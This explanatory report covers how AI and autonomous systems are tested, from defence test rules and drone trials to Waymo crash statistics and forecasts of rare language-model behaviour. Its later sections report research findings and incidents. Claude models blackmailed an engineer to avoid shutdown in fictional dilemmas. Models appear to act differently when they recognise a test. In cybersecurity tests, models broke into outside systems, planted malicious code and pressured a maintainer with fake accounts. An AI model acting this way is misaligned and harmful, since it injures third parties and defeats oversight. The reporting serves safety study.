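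The Department of Defense requires operational testers to set criteria for accepting shared data before they start collecting it. They must also have a way to review accepted data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. Under the 2020 instruction, the test team records the system's exact configuration and the actual conditions of each test. Without those records, testers could not tell which old results still apply.

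If the authority's testers flew in wet daylight at every wind level and every type of bridge, they would cover nine more of the 36 combinations, and sharing results would raise combined coverage from 25% to 50%. But if the company had changed its flight software between the two sets of flights, the authority could count them together only after showing that the change didn't affect the dry-weather results.

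Shared tests also reveal problems while the design is still cheap to change. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes this argument for early tests of how people and machines work together. But developers have an interest in good results, so sharing has limits. Under the 2020 instruction, integrated testing does not replace the initial operational test that US law requires before certain weapons programmes go into full production.

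### Testing the model inside the system

"Integrated testing" can also mean testing an AI component inside the complete system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires this in operational tests of AI. Testers must evaluate how the model interacts with the other components, the people who work with it and the system as a whole. They must also consider whether compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware has changed its behaviour.

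At this point, a model can perform worse than it did in component tests, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose the crack detector finds 95% of cracks in sharp photographs and 60% in blurred ones. In the company's test set, 2% of the photographs are blurred, so the detector finds about 94% of cracks overall. On the drone, vibration blurs 30% of the photographs, so the detector finds only 84.5%.

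Slow responses can also cause failures. An obstacle detector might take 0.2 seconds to respond on an office computer and 0.8 seconds on the drone's smaller one. At 2 metres per second, the drone travels 0.4 metres before it reacts in the first case and 1.6 metres in the second. If it starts 3 metres from a pier, the slower response brings it inside the 2-metre limit, even though the detector recognised the pier correctly both times.

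The Department of Defense warns that subsystems may appear to perform well separately but prove ineffective or inconsistent together. Testing them together is necessary but may not reveal every such problem, because some effects arise only in complex, real surroundings. A test of the assembled drone in a hangar would show the slow reaction, but the blur might appear only when the drone hovers in wind.

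The manual's rules on data address another way that good results can mislead. The Department of Defense distinguishes four datasets. Developers use training data to build the model and validation data to adjust its settings. They share a test dataset with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent test dataset to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three and must include both familiar and new kinds of example.

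The secrecy matters because developers can overfit to a test without meaning to. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of its crack detector, each of which would classify 90% of photographs correctly in the long run. It tries every version on the same 500 photographs and keeps the best. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 92.5% on average, by luck. It should score about 90% on photographs the company has never seen.

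The manual also has a loose rule on coverage: testers must define criteria for adequate testing, but they have to choose the pass mark themselves. The Department's examples of criteria include how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features in the data match those in the operating environment. The second is close to what Cody and colleagues measured.

These procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with correct answers, as the crack detector did. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The Department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. As of July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the Department's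 new name, showed no change to the manual. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department's buyers, showed no revision of the two instructions.

The exclusion has become more important since 2024. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable AI models, within 30 days of their release. A new board can waive testing requirements that don't come from statute. The general instruction on operational testing still covers generative systems the department buys through its normal acquisition process, but the manual's rules on independent data and on testing the model inside the system don't cover them.

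### From component to operational use

Testing usually matures from single components to the complete system in the hands of its users. The order makes sense because early tests are cheap enough to run in large numbers, while later ones are more realistic. The Department of Defense describes this as a trade-off, since methods that examine huge numbers of conditions can do so only by making simplifying assumptions. For the bridge drone, the stages might look like this:

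| Stage | What the testers run | What they can carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The crack detector alone, on stored photographs | Its error rate for each kind of photograph |
| Simulation | The flight software in a computer model of bridges and weather | A map of the conditions in which it is likely to fail |
| Mixed live and simulated trials | A real drone over an empty field, reacting to simulated lorries | The real hardware's response to dangerous events |
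| Live trials | The complete drone at a closed site | Measured performance in known conditions |
| Operational use | Ordinary operators inspecting working bridges | Performance in the conditions and with the people that approval would cover |

Engineers call the mixed stage live, virtual and constructive testing. The Department of Defense defines "live" as real people operating real systems, "virtual" as real people operating simulated systems, and "constructive" as simulated people operating simulated systems. Combining them lets testers expose a real drone to a near collision without putting anyone at risk.

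An average success rate is usually the worst result to carry from one stage to the next, because it depends on the mix of conditions at the earlier stage. The crack detector's 94% did not hold on the drone. Its separate rates of 95% for sharp photographs and 60% for blurred ones could still hold, and with a few flights to measure how often vibration causes blur, the engineers could have used them to predict the 84.5%. They would still need to check the prediction in flight, because it would fail if blur from vibration differed in an important way from the blur in the test set.

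Failures in simulation often apply to the real system more readily than successes do. If the flight software steers into a pier in a good simulation, the company has a reason to fix it before risking a real drone, whereas a run without collisions shows only that the software can avoid the simulated piers.

The stages also repeat. The Department of Defense advises testers to use large batches of cheap tests to find the limits of good performance, then spend expensive tests near those limits, because tests that the system is certain to pass or fail yield little new information. The success rate near the limits can understate the overall success rate in service. Suppose 10% of real inspections are near the drone's limits, and the drone succeeds on 70 of 100 live flights there. If it succeeds on 99% of easier inspections, its overall success rate would be about 96%. But the 99% comes from the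 simulation, so the company should also make some live flights in the supposedly easy conditions.

Rising success across these cycles, which engineers plot as a reliability growth curve, is one sign of maturity. Reviewers may also use technology readiness levels, a general scale of how developed a technology is.

### Checking the simulator

Simulation makes high coverage easy to achieve. The company could simulate a thousand flights in each of the authority's 36 combinations overnight and report 100% coverage, even though its live flights cover only 25%. The two figures should stay separate until someone has checked the simulator.

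The Department of Defense defines validation of a simulation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. A simulator that is good enough for estimating a drone's battery life may therefore be useless for predicting how close the drone comes to a pier.

To validate the simulator for clearance, the engineers would run the same flights in it and in the air, then compare the results. The Department of Defense tells testers to compare the variation as well as the average. For example, suppose the drone stays 3 metres from the pier on average in both, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.1 metres in the simulator and 0.5 metres in the air. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated drone will practically never come within 2 metres of the pier, but the real one will on about one flight in 44.

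The engineers should also look for conditions where the errors cluster. A simulator might match reality in calm air but be badly wrong near steel girders because nobody modelled their effect on the compass. The Department says that when realistic tests contradict large batches of simpler ones, the cause is usually a flaw in the simpler tests' assumptions or models. The engineers then have to correct the simulator and repeat the earlier runs. They should reserve some live flights for the next check, because the simulator will naturally match the flights they used to adjust it.

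Engineers call the remaining difference between simulated and real conditions the reality gap. Speed is one of simulation's main advantages, but the Department warns that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster can make the results less realistic. A successful check of the simulator against live flights also applies only to conditions like those of the flights. If every flight took place in dry weather, the check is weak evidence that the simulator models rain correctly.

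A simulator of bridges and weather cannot show how the drone's operators will behave. The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. The testers need ordinary operators for this, such as someone with two days' training who must decide whether to stop the drone when it turns towards a pier. The company's own pilots would be poor substitutes, because after 400 flights they know how the drone tends to behave.

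## How much testing supports a claim about rare failures?

Even tests that cover every condition in the operating domain have to run long enough to catch rare failures. None of the bridge drone's 400 trial flights injured anyone, but a drone that injures someone on one flight in 1,000 would have a 67% chance of completing 400 flights without an injury. The highways authority needs to know how high the injury rate could be despite the clean record.

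If every flight has the same chance p of causing an injury, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so people call this the rule of three. For 400 flights the limit is 0.75%, or about one injury in 133 flights. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 flights without an injury, which would take just over four years at 20 flights a day.

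The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. One failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 flights with one injury to make the same claim as 30,000 with none.

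### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company makes its 30,000 flights at 100 a day, and the drone fails only when a solar storm disturbs its satellite signal for a whole day. Flights on the same day then succeed or fail together, so the company effectively has 300 trials, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.01%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown, alongside the overall failure rate.

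The tests also have to represent real use. If 300 of the 30,000 flights were in the rain, the limit for wet flights alone is 1%. If a fifth of real inspections are wet and the drone fails only in the rain, its failure rate in service could be 0.2%, 20 times the rate the company claims.

The system must also stay the same, because even a repair can make it worse by introducing a new fault. If the company updates the flight software after 20,000 flights, only the last 10,000 are direct evidence about the new version, and the limit triples. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the evidence for a reliability claim come from a single version of the software.

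Testers also have to notice each failure. An injury is hard to miss, but a crack that the drone overlooks may go unnoticed for years. If testers catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before developers of self-driving cars did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems on airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

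In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one.

The obstacle is the number of inputs testers have to try. A flight controller receives ten or more every second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected wait would fall to 16 days if a system received one input a month and testers could run each in a tenth of a second. The limit is therefore less severe for a chatbot, since testers can send it thousands of questions in the time a drone takes to inspect one bridge.

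A popular remedy was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is reason to doubt independence, because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail.

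They also describe what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If the self-driving death rate matched the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years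 for the same fleet.

### What the largest driverless fleet has shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost as many as RAND's 275 million. It drove them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

RAND's figure, however, assumes a record without deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, was hit by another car and died, according to the local news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also counts deaths regardless of fault.

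With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above RAND's human figure. Waymo's fleet would need a total of about 435 million miles, with no second death, to bring the limit below that figure. Its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco area alone drove about 52 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the fleet could reach that total within two years, though another death would raise the target by more than 100 million miles. RAND's figure is a rough benchmark here because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a claim about deaths alone.

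Its case on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. The numbers below follow from the crash reductions that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but even the 95% upper limit for a count of three, 7.75, is only 13% of the 58 expected. The figure for all injuries depends more on a judgement, because Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

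*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even tiny bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

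The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same cities' streets. It doesn't support the same claim about motorways, where Waymo has few miles, or about snow, which these cities rarely get. It also gives little evidence about the latest software on its own, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. The company says it checks each new release separately before putting it on the road.

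Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human-driven cars includes old cars and distracted drivers. The age of the cars probably explains little of the gap. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. The recent models also had distracted drivers, so the study doesn't answer that part of the objection.

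Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a motorway it wasn't qualified for and stopped in the right-hand lane. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, as police records do for human drivers, and it excludes motorways, so it would leave out this crash for both reasons. The same article reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that other drivers had caused most of them.

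Nobody can do this calculation for the other driverless fleets, because a crash rate requires the miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that the fleets' operators publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to.

### Starting from prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock use only the miles driven as evidence. An assessor usually also knows something about a system before testing begins, such as how its designers built it or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with test results, but an optimistic prior can produce almost any answer. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use a conservative form in which the assessor specifies very little of the prior and pessimistic assumptions supply the rest.

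Suppose the authority wants 95% confidence that the drone's injury rate is no higher than p, or 1 in 10,000. It asks the engineers only how confident they are, before any flights, that the rate is no higher than ε, a stricter goal of 1 in 100,000. Call this confidence θ. The pessimistic assumption is that, if the drone misses the stricter goal, its rate is just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad drone is hardest to tell from a good one. The number of failure-free flights needed is then:

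$$n=\frac{\ln\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5 that the authority wants to reach.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Failure-free flights needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,000 |
| 50% | about 33,000 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

Engineers who are only 50% confident before testing still need all 30,000 flights of the ordinary rule. At 90% confidence they need just over a quarter as many, and at 95% they would need none, so the authority has to ask where the confidence comes from.

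A good track record can build confidence, but only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a company's last n products all met the target, an observer with no other information should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one meeting it. Reaching 90% would take eight successes in a row. The products would have to be similar enough to count as repeats of the same trial, and the company would need good evidence that each one met the target.

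A system's design can also justify confidence in its safety before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that substantially less road testing is needed when a vehicle's design gives strong reasons to expect it to be safe. It also notes that most established methods of gaining this confidence cannot be used with machine learning. A simple, proven circuit that keeps a drone away from people might justify a high θ, but a high θ would be much harder to justify if the drone relied on a neural network to recognise them.

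### Growth curves and unseen failures

Engineers can also estimate reliability from the failures they find and fix. They plot how the failure rate falls as they repair faults, fit a curve, and read off the current rate or the date when the system should reach its target. The Department of Defense recommends such curves for autonomous systems, with separate plots for measures such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. A programme manager can use them to see early that a system is improving too slowly.

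Reliability growth curves work less well for very low failure rates, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Butler and Finelli extended the curve for another program, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as engineers removed six bugs. By their extrapolation, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

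The Department of Defense warns that most reliability growth models ignore changes in the environment, so a curve fitted to summer flights may be badly wrong in winter. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of when human drivers took over from the software. But a new release may not be more reliable than the last, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for some road testing of each new version, whatever the curve predicts.

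A growth curve also doesn't tell engineers how many kinds of failure they have yet to see. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised an estimate that helps with this. If N is the number of trials and N₁ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next trial brings a new type is roughly:

$$P(\text{new type})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

The engineers might sort the drone's 20 failures from 400 flights by cause and find nine from gusts, five from glare, three from radio interference and one each from a bird, a wet lens and a steel girder. Three causes would have appeared only once, so the chance that the next flight fails from a new cause would be about 3/400, or 0.75%. At first, about three in 20 future failures, or 15%, would have new causes. If every cause had appeared several times, the engineers could reasonably believe they had found most of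 the common ones.

The estimate depends on how the engineers sort the failures. If they group the bird and the girder as "obstacles", only one cause has appeared exactly once, and the estimate falls to 0.25%. Because the original count is only three, the true figure could also easily be twice the estimate. The method still needs representative trials, and it doesn't predict whether the next new failure will be a blurred photograph or a crash.

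### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

The rule of three counts every trial without a failure equally, although some come much closer to failure than others. An engineer who records how close the drone came to the pier on each flight learns more than one who records only whether it hit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, applies a similar measure to language models. A model's replies vary, so even a question it nearly always refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful answer, which the researchers call the question's elicitation probability. They could often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for a harmful answer to appear.

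They forecast the riskiest question in a large set from a small sample of similar questions. They calculate the elicitation probability of each question in the sample, keep the ten highest and convert each probability p to a score, ψ:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit that line and extend it.

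Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in questions has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a one in ten chance. A tester with only 1,000 questions would probably see no harmful answers.

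The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. With samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

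The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average gap was less than two percentage points. But a developer who plans for billions of questions can't ignore a tiny probability. If 500,000 users each ask a question with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39%.

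In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for a key ingredient or term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one question would produce such a reply more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The errors in these forecasts were small, but the model was only answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently when carrying out a real task.

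The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the sample, so going from 1,000 test questions to a billion in use, a factor of a million, would extend the fitted line much further than anyone checked. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which questions are in the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using real questions to check whether the line still fits.

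The study varied the number of questions but not the kind. Attackers change their questions once they learn what a model refuses, and users find new tasks for it, so a sample from last month may not represent next month's questions. The forecast also depends on the model answering a test question as it would answer the same question from a real user.

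## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A failure rate from testing is only useful if the system behaves the same way once people rely on it. Even a huge number of trials can't guarantee this. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests. The developer may have trained the system to pass the test without giving it the broader property the testers cared about. Or the system may respond to signs of a test and act differently when they are absent.

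### When the conditions change

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes between testing and use. Suppose the bridge drone's crack detector finds 95% of cracks and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound surfaces. In a test set where half the photographs show cracks, 95% of its alarms are correct. On working bridges, where perhaps one photograph in 100 shows a crack, only 16% of its alarms are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both settings, so the company could have predicted the drop if it had known how rare cracks are. Predicting the effect of winter salt stains that look like cracks would have been impossible from the test results, because they contain no data on such stains.

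Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of chat. This had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it didn't prepare them to act through tools. In fictional dilemmas where tools were available, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Misaligned behaviour (acting against the developer's intentions) fell substantially after the researchers added descriptions of tools to the old training requests, even though the requests were otherwise unchanged and the tools were of no use for them. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

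In the insurers' study of Waymo, the reduction in crashes was more than twice as large in Phoenix as in San Francisco, so extrapolating from Phoenix would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, argues that developers need real-world tests to uncover latent failures, which stay hidden until particular conditions bring them out. She warns that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that some unexpected behaviour in language models, such as a user getting round a model's restrictions through role play, appears only when testing resembles deployment.

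### Training for the test

Suppose the highways authority tests whether the drone avoids people by placing a dummy in a yellow jacket in its path. If the company trains the drone on thousands of pictures of yellow jackets, the drone will pass, but the pass will be only weak evidence that it avoids people.

To study safety training, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took an unethical option in three kinds of fictional dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different material and measured again.

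| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

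Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour on separate automated audits, whereas the advice training improved the audit results, even though the two look equally good in the last two rows. The advice material resembles the test far less, because a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through. The quality of the training answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of unethical choices went back up to 19%.

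Training on documents about that statement, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped. In one comparison, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, again using material that did not copy the test.

Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

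A reviewer needs to know what the developer trained on before deciding how much weight to give a score of 1%. The separate audits are stronger evidence, but only while they stay out of training. Because the audits are also tests, the study shows only that advice training carried over from one set of tests to another, not how the models behave with the public.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

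Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Most confusion in this area comes from treating a measurement of one of these as a measurement of another.

A model's ability to recognise a test is the easiest to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not match any company's actual traffic. The models were also asked directly,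 and they may not consider whether they are being tested when no one prompts them to.

How often models mention being tested varies widely. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on some tests for scheming (cited by Li and colleagues). Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but that is weak evidence that they haven't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

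It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The *Disentangling* paper cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores, but the prompts that look like tests may be ones that models refuse more often anyway. Better evidence comes from experiments in which altering the internal signal for "this is a test" changed how often models complied with harmful requests. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in open models, detecting a test was only weakly linked to behaving differently, though it examined the change in behaviour in depth for just one model. Nobody can yet use a model's recognition score to correct its safety score.

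Even the direction of the error depends on the model. Let a be the rate of harmful actions when a model takes its task for a test, b the rate when it takes the task for real, and s the share of tasks that it takes for tests. The overall rate is:

$$r=s\,a+(1-s)\,b$$

Suppose that two hypothetical models each take 80% of tests for tests, and mistake 1% of real tasks for tests.

| Model | a | b | Rate in tests | Rate in use |
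|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well when it suspects a test | 0% | 5% | 1% | about 5% |
| Behaves badly when it thinks nothing is real | 30% | 0% | 24% | 0.3% |

In tests, the first model looks five times safer than it is in use, and the second looks 80 times more dangerous. The second model can still do harm in use. At a rate of 0.3%, it would do harm in 300 of 100,000 tasks, each time because it mistook reality for a test. Something similar happened in 2026.

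### Real systems that looked like an exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using a password leaked from one of them.

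The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as what the model believed and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an explicit statement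 that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

My formula's neat split between two beliefs does not fit this model well.

It assumes that a model's beliefs determine its behaviour, but here the stated belief changed a lot while the behaviour barely changed.

The reminder's timing had a larger effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A short test could therefore greatly overstate how well a model obeys a limit during a task that runs for hours.

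Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, responded to a different kind of warning. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced this to zero.

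Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that was impossible to solve within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The failed prediction was as much a gap in coverage as a problem of test awareness, and such causes often overlap.

### The institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures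 in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

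Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. An assessor who interviews a model about a situation may therefore get a poor forecast of what it will do ten hours into a task.

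The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and which obstacle appeared most often in its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
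| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but that score doesn't justify the same prediction for both models. GPT-5.5's rate might well rise if an attack became easier.

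The improvement in Anthropic's later models is hard to interpret because they raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may be better behaved, or better at noticing when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32% has the opposite problem, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

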